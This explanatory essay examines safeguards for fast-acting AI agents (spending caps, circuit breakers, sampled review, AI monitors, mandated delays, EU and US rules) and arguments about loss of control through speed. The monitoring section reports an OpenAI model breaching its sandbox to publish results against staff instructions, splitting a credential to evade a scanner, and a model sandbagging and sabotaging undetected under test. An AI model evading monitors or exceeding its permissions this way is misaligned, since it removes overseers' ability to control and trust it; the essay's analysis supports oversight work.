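The simplest safeguard is to make the harmful action impossible for the agent. The online shop might let its agent edit the discount code and run tests, but block its access to customer records, cap its spending at $200 a day and let it change at most 100 prices an hour. If software outside the agent enforces these limits, they hold even when the agent misreads its instructions. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes building whole applications this way. A written specification lists what each agent may do, and a separate layer of software checks the agents' interactions against it.

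A cap limits the damage whether or not anyone is watching. The agent that set ten wrong prices a second would reach the cap after ten seconds, leaving 100 wrong prices instead of the 1,200 it set while the engineer was reacting. The check itself takes almost no time, but the cap can slow legitimate work. A planned update of 5,000 prices would take about two days. The shop could lift the cap for that job, but that would remove the limit when an error could do the most damage.

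Limits on single agents can fail when agents work in groups. Fifty copies that may each spend $200 can spend $10,000 together. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend caps for the whole platform, covering the number of helper agents, their calls to outside services and their use of computing power. They also describe how an agent that lacks a permission can ask another agent that has it to act on its behalf. The second agent may comply because the request comes from inside the system. To prevent this, an agent that delegates a task should pass on only the authority the task needs. The software should also check permissions again at every sensitive action, because a single check at the start of a long job would miss a permission withdrawn halfway through.

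Permitted actions can also cause harm in combination. An agent allowed to read the customer list and send e-mails can send the list to a stranger. People also loosen limits that get in their way, as many Claude Code users did when they wrote rules to skip its permission prompts.

A company can keep a person in the loop for only the few actions that nobody can undo, so that the rest of the work keeps its speed. Reid and colleagues include high-value commitments to other organisations in this group. Once a supplier has shipped the goods, getting out of the order may take negotiation or a legal dispute, which run at human speed. But an action can become irreversible after the agent has taken it. For example, a shop can correct a wrong price only until somebody buys the item, which may take seconds if it is popular.

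### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker halts the whole system when a measured quantity crosses a limit, whereas a cap refuses one action. The shop could, for example, halt its agent whenever the average listed price of its goods falls by more than 5 per cent within ten minutes. A breaker causes no delay until it trips, and the five-second pause of 2010 showed that even a very short halt can help. Sandberg argues that a breaker is useful only if the quantity it measures is a necessary and sufficient sign of trouble, and of high quality.

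The quantity is sufficient if it crosses the limit only when something is wrong. The shop's rule doesn't meet this condition, because a planned summer sale would also trip the breaker. The agent would then be idle until an engineer investigated and restarted it. After a few false alarms, the shop would probably raise the limit.

The quantity is necessary if it crosses the limit whenever trouble occurs. The shop's rule fails this test too. If the agent cuts a $100 item to $1 in a shop that sells 5,000 different items, the average price falls by only two cents. Customers could buy the entire stock of that item without tripping the breaker.

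Quality is about whether the shop measures the right thing. If the faulty code applies the discount twice at the checkout, customers pay too little while every listed price stays the same. Sandberg gives a stock market example, in which the volume and value of trades are sensible measures but can miss subtle changes in how prices move together, which may be early signs of a wider crisis.

Changing the limit only trades one kind of error for another. At 2 per cent instead of 5, the shop would catch more faults but also interrupt more sales. Adding breakers on other quantities would catch more kinds of trouble, but each would add false alarms. For resources that many agents share, Reid and colleagues suggest a graded response that first slows the agents and pauses the whole system only if use keeps rising. A false alarm then causes less disruption, so the company can set a lower first limit.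 They also recommend keeping the triggers secret, so that agents don't learn to stay just below them.

Sandberg warns that circuit breakers can create a false sense of security, because they stop events described in advance and may let anything else through. This is a bigger problem for AI agents than for stock exchanges. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt point out in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that agents often work in situations nobody anticipated, so nobody has specified what should trigger the stop. They also doubt that rolling a system back to an earlier state will always work, since there may be no safe state to return to after an irreversible action.

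### Checking a sample

A company can also let the agents work without interruption and have people check a random sample of their actions afterwards, which takes far fewer reviewers. For the 1,000 agents that together took 20,000 reviewable actions an hour, a 1 per cent sample is 200 actions an hour. At 30 seconds each, two people could review them, compared with 167 for the full set.

The drawback is that a 1 per cent sample includes any particular bad action only 1 per cent of the time. If there are n bad actions, the chance that at least one is in the sample is:

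1 − 0.99<sup>n</sup>

For 100 bad actions, this is about 63 per cent. That is also the chance of catching one, provided the reviewers recognise what they see. If they recognise only half of the bad actions, the chances are much lower:

| Number of bad actions | Chance of catching at least one, if reviewers recognise all they see | If they recognise half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 10% | 5% |
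| 100 | 63% | 39% |
| 300 | 95% | 78% |

Sampling catches repeated mistakes well but often misses rare disasters. It will probably reveal an agent that regularly misreads the discount rules, but not one that deletes the customer database once.

The calculation also assumes that the company picks each action separately. If it picks 1 per cent of whole jobs, and all 100 bad actions belong to one job, the chance of catching any of them falls back to 1 per cent. But someone who reads a whole job may notice harm that no single action reveals, such as when an agent looks up the customer list and then e-mails it to a stranger. A company could sample both single actions and whole jobs.

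Catching a bad action afterwards only repairs the damage if somebody can still undo it. If reviewers sample 1 per cent of actions, one wrong price from the agent that set ten a second would land in the sample about every ten seconds, but a reviewer might not look at it until the next morning. The shop could then correct the prices and stop the agent from repeating the mistake, but it could not easily get back the goods it had already sent out.

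### A second AI as the monitor

A second AI can check every action without falling behind, because language models read faster than they write. A model needs a separate pass through its layers for each token it writes, but it can read a long stretch of text in a single pass. Suppose the shop's agent writes 500 tokens at each step, at 50 tokens a second, which takes ten seconds. A monitor that writes at the same speed needs a little over 0.4 seconds to read those tokens and write a 20-token verdict. If the agent waits for each verdict, it loses about 4 per cent of its speed. The shop can also start another monitor for every agent it adds, which it can't do with engineers.

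The main drawback is the computing power required. If the monitor reread the whole record at each of the sixty steps in the discount repair, it would read 915,000 tokens, about 30 times as many as the agent wrote. The monitor can avoid most of that work by storing its earlier calculations, but this takes up memory.

Monitors need the whole record because a harmful plan can consist of steps that each look acceptable. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited use inside OpenAI, staff told the model to post some results only on the company's internal chat service. The task's instructions were to publish them on GitHub, so the model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and published them there. On another task, a scanner blocked the model from using a credential, so it split the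 credential into pieces to get past the scanner.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that follows the model's whole sequence of actions. If the monitor finds signs that the model is bypassing a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. To test this, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and that everything they missed was low severity.

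In one of those misses, the model issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end on that machine, and the command failed only because it timed out. OpenAI doesn't say what share of bad actions the monitor caught or how often it raised a false alarm. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after that. OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the same day it connected its agents with the break-in at Hugging Face. It had not focused its monitoring on the test runs behind the break-in.

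An agent that keeps trying also has more chances to get past a monitor. In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic check in Claude Code blocked 89 per cent of dangerous commands. If an agent tried six different dangerous commands and the check had the same chance of stopping each one, the chance of at least one getting through would be about 50 per cent. Claude Code returns to asking for approval after three blocks in a row, which would reduce that chance to about 30 per cent. So a fairly simple limit can make up for some of a monitor's mistakes.

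### Why should anyone trust the monitor?

A company with a good monitor can trust its agents less, but it has to trust the monitor, which may well make the same mistakes as the agents. Reid and colleagues cite a test of more than 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. If an agent misapplies the discount rules, the monitor may make the same error and approve the result immediately. Using a different model as the monitor helps, but the 60 per cent figure suggests that it won't remove the problem.

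Training an agent to avoid a monitor's flags carries the same danger as training it on a tired supervisor's approvals. Reid and colleagues recommend keeping the monitor's scores out of training.

Many monitors rely on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down while it works. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it sometimes got away with sabotage. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI had asked the model to deceive. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden in code.

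In other tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions. On more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Fewer flags could mean that the model behaved better or that the monitor noticed less. OpenAI's other tests support the first explanation, but a low number of flags is weaker evidence of good behaviour when a model is harder to monitor.

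Several OpenAI researchers had warned about this in a 2025 paper they co-wrote, which called the monitoring of written reasoning valuable but "fragile", as Gizmodo reports. According to Fortune (2026), some safety experts were alarmed that Astra uses a looped Transformer. This design runs the text through the same layers several times, so a model can do more of its reasoning before it writes anything. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now runs a forecasting organisation, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard.

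The pursuit of speed could make models harder to monitor. Written reasoning takes time, and Gwern suggested shortening it as one way to make models faster. A company that does this gets quicker answers, but its monitor has less reasoning to read.

One alternative is to monitor the numbers inside the model as well as its words. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI is adding classifiers that do this, along with automated investigators that examine suspicious cases. OpenAI describes monitoring as an extra layer of protection and relies mainly on training models to behave well.

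People still have to check the alarms. If a monitor wrongly flags 1 per cent of 20,000 actions an hour, it raises 200 false alarms. At five minutes each, these would occupy 17 people. If staff fall behind, the outcome depends on what the system does with alarms nobody has checked. According to eWeek, OpenAI now halts a flagged process unless staff can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, though the half hour may be a target for answering alerts rather than an automatic cut-off. If it is a cut-off, an overloaded team slows the agents down instead of letting more work through unchecked. But half an hour is a long time for AI agents. Those that attacked Hugging Face needed only 26 minutes to share the first credentials they extracted.

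### Slowing down on purpose

A delay before an action takes effect gives people or monitors time to cancel it. If the delay is shorter than the response time, the harm that still gets through is:

actions per second × (response time − delay)

The agent set ten prices a second, so the engineer who needed two minutes to stop it faced 1,200 wrong prices. If the shop held every new price for one minute before showing it to customers, 600 would get through. If it held them for two minutes, none would. The agent could still work at the same speed, but each price would appear two minutes late. The delay helps only if a person or a monitor is checking the prices during those two minutes.

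Delays slow work far more when each step depends on the one before. A one-minute hold after each of the sixty steps in the discount repair would add an hour to a job that takes twenty minutes. A single hold before the release would add one minute and still protect customers. The best place for a delay is therefore usually just before the agent's work affects someone outside the company. Even there, a delay can do harm if the release closes a security hole that thieves are already using.

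A fixed hold ends by itself, so the length of the delay is predictable. Luo and Leon-Garcia instead include checkpoints at which the agent pauses until a person gives permission or answers a question. A checkpoint guarantees that somebody responds before the agent continues, but the wait could last all night. In both cases, the delay falls on the company that slows its own agents, while much of the benefit may go to customers or other companies. Sandberg cites a model of several teams racing to build the first transformative AI, in which safety work slows a team down. The teams tend to neglect safety, and the risk is greater when they know each other's progress.

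A rule that applies to everyone spreads the burden of slowing down more fairly. Reid and colleagues suggest mandatory delays for markets where many agents trade, to stop the agents from reacting to one another too quickly for anyone to step in. Sandberg mentions similar delays as a way to restrain high-frequency trading. Customers would still wait longer, and competitors outside the market could ignore the rule.

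Developers sometimes pause training to improve their safeguards. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, while it strengthened its research environments and expanded its monitoring. When the company announced this in August 2026, its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that Astra might reach the company's Critical level of hacking ability. The pause was voluntary, and OpenAI could end it at any time.

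### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The person responsible must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
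- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state with a button or something similar

No company has to meet these requirements yet. In 2026, the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses, such as education and the administration of justice, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that is part of certain regulated products. Many agents will never fall under Article 14. The shop's agent, for example, would probably not count as high-risk.

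Suppose a college uses an AI agent to sort 1,000 applications in two minutes. A person checking each one for five minutes would need about 83 hours. A stop button would be easy to provide, but the agent would probably finish before anyone pressed it. The power to reverse a decision would be more useful if the college held back the rejection letters for a week, so that staff had time to examine the doubtful cases and a sample of the rest.

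It is unclear whether that would be enough. Article 14 sets no maximum speed or response time, and it requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". Gardhouse and colleagues argue that it assumes people can follow a system's behaviour in real time and halt or reverse what it does, both of which are difficult with agents. The company that supplies the system must build in oversight or specify measures for its customers to take. Customers must assign competent people to oversee the system but, as Gardhouse and colleagues read the Act, are not clearly required to carry out the specified measures. Technical standards due in late 2026 may clarify what suppliers have to do.

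The US Defense Department's rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, places human judgement earlier in the process. Its January 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person in the loop for each shot. If a weapon cannot complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off the attack or request further instructions. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The exceptions include some supervised systems that defend bases or ships against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target equipment rather than people.

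A fast weapon can meet this standard more easily than a fast agent can meet Article 14, because a commander can exercise judgement by deciding when to switch the system on and what it may attack. But the commander has to predict the conditions correctly, and the Patriot shootdowns in Iraq showed what can happen when that prediction is wrong.

### Do these safeguards preserve human control?

In *We Need AI Systems That Can Govern Themselves*, an article in the computing society magazine Communications of the ACM, the engineer Rahul Chandel argues that oversight has to move at machine speed. His team ran a platform that sent two million messages a second across 47 markets, but every new algorithm waited weeks for legal and compliance reviews. He wants companies to write their rules into the software. For example, a program could block an algorithm that fails a country's requirements, or hold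 a suspicious payment at once instead of waiting for an audit. He claims that such systems have handled billions in value more reliably than manual reviews, but gives no figures for the comparison.

A reader objects in the comments that this puts oversight inside the system it is supposed to control, as if corporations wrote and enforced their own laws. The reader argues that legal and ethical rules need interpretation, and that code that applies them too fast for anyone to check is unaccountable, however complete its records. Chandel replies that people would still write the rules, and that the software would handle only routine compliance and pass anything serious to a person. This is more modest than the article's proposal, which also had systems interpreting changing policies "without human mediation".

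An opinion article on Mondaq, a website for legal and business commentary, defends machine oversight as a way to give people back control they have lost. It argues that people cannot stay in the loop with the most complex and consequential agents, because these agents are too fast and too hard to understand. It proposes that machines watch the agents and give people warnings they can act on, as factory safety systems do. But the article estimates that the technology is at least a year from being ready, and suggests that many companies should limit agents to internal office work for now.

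The two sides are partly talking about different safeguards. A cap of 100 price changes an hour preserves the shop's control, since people chose the number and can check whether the software enforced it. A monitor that judges whether a discount is fair to customers makes a decision that the shop's staff used to make, and they see only the cases it sends them. The reader's objection is much stronger against the monitor than against the cap.

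Sandberg expects pressure to automate more of these decisions. Fast, well-defined routines are obviously valuable, so organisations may come to prefer them to slow, messy ones that need intelligence. To find out how far this has gone, the shop could have its staff decide a random sample of the cases the monitor settled alone, without seeing its decisions. If the staff's decisions often differ from the monitor's, the monitor is setting a discount policy that nobody at the shop chose.

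## Could speed alone take events out of human control?

Speed alone could take away people's chance to correct AI systems. This would be catastrophic only if the uncorrected systems did something terrible, so the risk also depends on their goals. Agents at AI companies already do more than people can follow, but the best available estimate is that AI does not yet speed up its own development enough to make the acceleration self-sustaining.

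### From speed to catastrophe

Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart set out the case that speed could cost humans control in AI Impacts' 2024 *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*. X-risk, or existential risk, is the danger of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss. They compare the problem to stopping a car, which keeps moving until the driver reacts. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car covers 21 metres at 50 kilometres an hour and 42 metres at 100 before braking starts, and better brakes can't shorten that distance.

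The argument has four premises:

1. Advances in AI may bring very rapid changes in AI itself, in other technologies and in society.
2. Faster change leaves people less able to control events, because they need time to make choices that are better than random.
3. Events could become so fast that people play a negligible part in them.
4. If people are not continually involved in choosing the future, it will probably be bad by human standards.

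Control here includes foreseeing problems, noticing them while they are small, understanding a situation before responding, and changing course, as well as being able to press a stop button.

### What would speed up?

AI Impacts distinguishes four kinds of speed. AI systems may act faster than the people they replace. Companies may develop new AI systems faster than earlier technologies of similar importance were developed. AI may produce other technologies, such as weapons, faster than people did. Finally, all this technology may change society faster than before.

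The strongest evidence is that AI can act quickly, since agents have been faster than freelancers on tasks that both completed. But fast action does not guarantee fast change in society. Developers who adopted AI tools wrote far more code but released only a little more finished software. Developing new weapons would also be slowed by the need for experiments and physical equipment. These delays support an objection listed by Grace and colleagues, that AI may not accelerate progress much more than other technologies have.

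Each kind of speed also needs its own remedy. The online shop can cap its agent at 100 price changes an hour, but that doesn't help if the shop switches to a more capable agent every few months, before staff have had time to learn how the current one fails.

### Can the response speed up too?

AI can also help people detect and respond to danger, as it helped Hugging Face investigate the break-in. Sandberg points out that nothing changes if a process and its controller speed up equally. People lose control only if the process speeds up more than its controller.

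Any step that still needs a person makes it harder to keep up with a faster AI. The engineer at the online shop needed two minutes to stop the agent, including 20 seconds to decide and press the button. If an AI monitor helped her notice the problem in 5 seconds and understand it in another 5, she would need only 30 seconds. But if the agent also became ten times faster, it would set 3,000 wrong prices before she stopped it, up from 1,200. Even if she noticed and understood the problem instantly, it would set 2,000. To keep up, she would have to let the monitor stop the agent without her, which means trusting the monitor's judgement.

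Sandberg uses the term "cybernetic gap" for the difference in speed between a process and whatever controls it. He also describes an "ethical gap" between the speed of computation and the speed of the human world, which makes it hard to decide what goals the machines should have. Suppose a shop's AI agent finds that it can charge each customer a different price. A program could block this in milliseconds, but someone first has to decide whether it is wrong. Managers, customers and perhaps a court could take months to do that, and a faster computer would do little to shorten the debate.

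Faster monitoring therefore helps much more with the cybernetic gap than with the ethical one. Sandberg's most serious example is nuclear war. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington, just long enough for the governments to negotiate by telephone. A missile between Islamabad and Delhi takes five minutes. A computer might confirm the launch within seconds, but leaders there would still have very little time to consider whether it was an accident.

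Slow deliberation can coexist with fast action if each level of decision-making stays connected to the next. Sandberg describes constitutions that change slowly, laws that change faster, and policies that change faster still. Control breaks down when people at a slow level no longer understand the faster one beneath it. He suggests that this contributed to the financial crisis, because regulators did not understand the new financial products.

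### Would losing control be a disaster?

Speed alone does not establish the last premise. An airbag fires before the driver can decide whether it should, and drivers are safer for it. Its designers knew what they wanted it to do and could test whether it did. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that fast AI systems would bring about something people would have rejected.

AI systems that act too fast for people to oversee could take events out of human control in several ways. The systems might have learned goals that their developers did not intend. Their goals might be right at first but become outdated as circumstances or people's values change. Or each system might do what its owner wants while the systems together cause harm, as trading programs did in the Flash Crash.

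*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that catastrophe does not require a hostile machine. It also warns against treating a widening gap between AI's capabilities and human control as proof of disaster, since safeguards may still leave an adequate safety margin. However, a gap that has stopped growing may already be unsafe.

Speed makes mistaken goals more harmful. An error in a system's goals does harm until someone notices and corrects it. If the system acts too fast for people to intervene, its developers have to get the goals right the first time, including for situations they did not foresee.

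Another objection is that deliberate steering may have mattered little to humanity's survival so far, in which case people would lose little by giving it up. This is a reasonable doubt about how far governments guide history, but the control that Grace and colleagues describe also includes ordinary corrections, such as an engineer fixing a fault or a customer complaining. Even without central planning, these corrections all depend on people having time to notice a problem and act.

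The argument may also be too broad. The telegraph and the computer sped up events as well, and a warning that applies to every fast technology doesn't help identify the dangerous ones. One reply is that AI agents make decisions, while most earlier machines only carried them out faster. But trading programs also make decisions, and the damage from market crashes involving them was limited because exchanges could pause the market and cancel trades. So whether people can still stop a machine and undo the results seems to matter more than whether it decides quickly.

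AI Impacts notes that the burden of proof should be high for an event as rare as the destruction of humanity. If each of the four premises has a 70 per cent chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all four are true is 24 per cent. Adding the premise about goals, with the same probability, lowers this to 17 per cent. Still, a far smaller chance of extinction would justify a lot of caution. Sienicki and Sienicki want separate evidence for each step from a local failure to a permanent catastrophe, including evidence that people could not intervene or recover.

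### How long would people have?

Bostrom uses the word "take-off" for the transition from AI at the human level to AI far beyond it. *Superintelligence 6*, another set of notes for the reading group on his book, gives the lengths of his three cases. Sandberg describes what people could do in each:

| Take-off | How long it lasts | What people could do |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Study the problem, debate it and respond with considered decisions |
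| Moderate | Months or years | Act, mainly on plans made in advance |
| Fast | Minutes to days | Almost nothing, because events outpace human decisions |

Sandberg calls plans that people can start quickly "cached" actions. If a moderate take-off lasted six months and a new law usually took two years, legislators could not pass one in time. But if they had already given a regulator the power to halt training when an agreed measure crossed a limit, the regulator could do so within a day. People might still make a few simple decisions on the spot, especially if the take-off lasted several years. In a fast take-off, only safeguards that were already running would help.

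A prepared plan, like a circuit breaker, covers only the events its makers imagined. People therefore need to prepare for several possibilities and practise the plans. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends preparing for ethical questions too, such as the rights of digital beings, because there would be no time for long deliberation or trial and error.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord call a take-off fast if it lasts days, weeks or months, and slow if it lasts years or decades. A six-month transition would be fast by their definition but moderate by Bostrom's.

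The length of the take-off also affects how much people can learn from early accidents. Joe Carlsmith, whom AI Impacts quotes, points out that researchers and governments have little time to act on the first serious warnings if highly capable AI arrives soon after them. The break-in at Hugging Face was one such warning, and OpenAI released a more capable model, Astra, about two months later.

### Would a take-off be fast?

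Bostrom models the growth of a system's intelligence with a simple equation:

rate of improvement = effort applied / difficulty of further improvement

Bostrom expects the effort put into improving AI to grow once it reaches the human level, because success attracts money and people. The effort would grow faster still after the "crossover", when the system itself does most of the work of improving it. If the difficulty of making improvements stayed the same, a system twice as capable would improve twice as fast, which is exponential growth. If the difficulty doubled along with the capability, the system would keep improving at the same rate. Bostrom thinks a fast or moderate take-off is likely, though he doesn't rule out a slow one.

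The step leading to the crossover is the weakest. *Superintelligence 6* uses Google to show how far away the crossover can be. If Google made searches 10 per cent faster and its employees spent 0.5 per cent of their working time searching, they would save only 0.05 per cent of their time. The next improvement would arrive 1.0005 times as fast. Most tools that help their own makers have a similarly weak effect.

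Bostrom also suggests that the lack of one insight might hold AI back, and that finding it might then carry AI suddenly past the human level. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* calls this grossly implausible, given how complex human intelligence is and how steadily AI has progressed over 60 years. Bostrom's other suggestion is that a new human-level AI could quickly learn a great deal by reading the internet. One objection, raised in the comments under *Superintelligence 6*, is that an earlier, weaker AI would probably have read it already. Language models support this objection, because developers trained them on huge amounts of online text long before the models could do most professional work.

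### Why would anyone remove the safeguards?

A developer might remove human checks because it expects its rivals to remove theirs. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyses this with a model of several teams racing to build the first powerful AI.

Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, so when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

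Start with the case in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to the team than letting a rival win. But the team already wins one time in n, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

ε × s × e / μ = ε / n, which gives s = μ / (e × n)

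If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose full safety. For μ = 2, the model gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The risk rises with the number of teams and the hostility between them. It also rises when teams know each other's progress, because a team that knows it is behind has a reason to cut corners, and a leader that knows a rival is close has a reason to do the same.

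Human review fits the model if it prevents disasters but slows the team down. As machines get faster, review takes up a larger share of the time, so the incentive to drop it grows. In the model, this amounts to a lower μ, because cutting precautions matters more in the race and skill matters less.

The pressure to cut safety disappears under some conditions. If nobody knows any team's capability, no team cuts safety once μ (how much capability matters relative to risk-taking in deciding the winner) is at least e × n, where e is the enmity between teams and n is the number of teams. Teams can make that more likely by merging, which lowers n, or by building trust and sharing discoveries, which lowers e. Armstrong and colleagues also suggest that teams could agree to take more precautions than they would without an agreement.

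The model also assumes that making AI safer always slows development. A comment on a discussion page, *AI arms race*, suggests that developers may need some safety for their AI to work in the real world. For example, customers would soon abandon an agent that deleted their data. This should encourage companies to fix faults that customers notice, but not dangers that appear only after a system has become very powerful.

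The teams in the model choose their safety level once, whereas real companies can respond to accidents and to one another. OpenAI's voluntary two-week pause in training shows that a company will accept at least a short delay for safety.

### What is happening inside AI companies?

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much of the company's own AI research its model Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the work as of August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leads" means that the AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, which is roughly equivalent to having a human on the loop. Claude does not work fully autonomously in any of the areas Anthropic measured.

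A company's use of AI can evidently change a lot while a slower institution, such as the EU, is still bringing its rules on human oversight into force.

In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checks all their actions before they take effect. That month it examined more than a billion decisions, or about 370 a second, and blocked roughly 21,000 of them, or one in 47,000. A separate system examines records of the work afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for another automated review. About 50 of these reach people.

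At ten minutes each, one person could read those 50 cases in a little over eight hours. These reviews are only part of the human oversight at Anthropic, since employees also supervise their own agents, but they show how much people already depend on machines to choose what they see. People play a negligible part in most individual decisions, but they still set the tasks and supervise the results, so the third premise in the argument from speed is true of single actions but not of the research as a whole.

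The index does not measure how fast research is going. If the 26 per cent were a share of working time, and Claude did that part instantly while everything else kept its old pace, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, since AI at least collaborates on more than 90 per cent of the work. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that relying on AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks.

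Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, investigate whether AI's contribution to AI research could keep progress accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. Their basic model adds two effects. One is how past improvements in algorithms affect the rate of new ones. The other works through AI itself, because better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds improvements faster:

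total feedback = direct effect + (algorithms' effect on AI × AI's effect on research)

Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage rise in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. If the total is above 1, the growth rate rises and progress accelerates. If the total is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant, and if it is below 1, the growth rate falls. With a direct effect of 0.5 and effects of 0.5 and 0.6 in the brackets, the total is 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.8, so growth slows. If AI became twice as useful to research, the total would be 1.1 and progress would accelerate.

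Cunningham and colleagues compare the model with real data using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which scores the ability of AI models. They estimate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. Since the launch of coding agents, each point has raised it by around 9 per cent. A ten-point gain would multiply productivity by 2.4 at that rate, compared with 4 at the 15 per cent rate.

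So the feedback does not yet seem strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself, but Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation. They see ample evidence that the effect has been growing and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The feedback could also weaken if research ran short of human judgement, good data, or computing power for experiments. This resembles the dispute over Greenblatt and Lifland's imaginary companies, but here the threshold can be measured.

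Even if the figure of 9 per cent is correct, it is weak evidence of whether people can keep up. Another mathematical model, *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), shows that progress can be rapid without amplifying itself, for example when researchers simply become more productive. It also shows that amplification can begin before any acceleration is visible. If companies share their improvements, the industry can amplify its own progress even when no single company does. Regulators who wait for clear signs of acceleration, or who watch one company at a time, might therefore act too late.

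### Should developers slow down?

Slowing development would give people more time to prepare and respond. In June 2026, Anthropic called for a way to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced AI development worldwide, with checks on compliance, The Next Web reports in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic argued that one company pausing alone would only change which company leads. In the race model, too, a team that takes more care than its rivals is more likely to lose. The checks matter because any company that secretly broke the agreement could get ahead.

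The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes three possible futures that Anthropic presented with its proposal. Progress might stall, perhaps for lack of energy or chips. It might continue with people still choosing the direction, so that a company of 100 could do the work of 10,000 or more. Or AI might take over its own improvement entirely. Anthropic considers a stall unlikely and believes it is on the second path. Human code review is already its bottleneck, so the company has a commercial reason to reduce review, even though its own concerns would justify keeping it.

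In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for government regulation and an industry-wide slowdown. Ghaffary describes the responses in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. President Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected new rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia argued that AI companies would pace development safely on their own. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said companies should rely on independent evaluators and advisers to make sure their models are safe.

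These positions differ mainly over who should be able to slow a company down. OpenAI's pause in August is some evidence for Altman's view, though it was short and came after a serious break-in. A company that paused for a year would give up far more, and the race model suggests that few would do so while rivals continued. Independent evaluators could warn of a danger, but their warnings would achieve little if they came too late or nobody had the authority to act on them.

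Another argument against slowing down does not depend on trusting the companies. Sandberg, following Bostrom, distinguishes between a state risk, which lasts as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition, and a transition risk, which comes from leaving it. The possibility of nuclear war is a state risk. If advanced AI could end it, every year of delay would prolong the danger. If that risk were 0.5 per cent a year, a two-year delay would add about one percentage point, so it would be worthwhile only if preparation during that time reduced the risk from the arrival of advanced AI by more than that.

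The value of a delay therefore depends on how people use it. Sandberg expects extra time to help most with problems that people solve by learning from experience, which seem to include finding out how agents fail and practising how to stop them. Companies could also shift effort towards protective technologies without slowing down overall, an approach Bostrom calls differential technology development. Anthropic has room to do so, since about 6 per cent of its computing power for AI research went to safety in a sample week in July. That share may understate its safety effort, because some safety work depends more on people than on computing.

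Anthropic wants other AI companies to publish similar measurements, which could raise or lower the risk. In the race model, two hostile teams take full precautions at μ = 2 if neither knows its own or the other's capability, but the risk of disaster is 42 per cent if both capabilities are known. However, companies can't check an agreement to slow down without knowing about one another's progress, and Armstrong and colleagues accept that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust needed for one. Publishing the figures is therefore safer as part of such an agreement than during a race.
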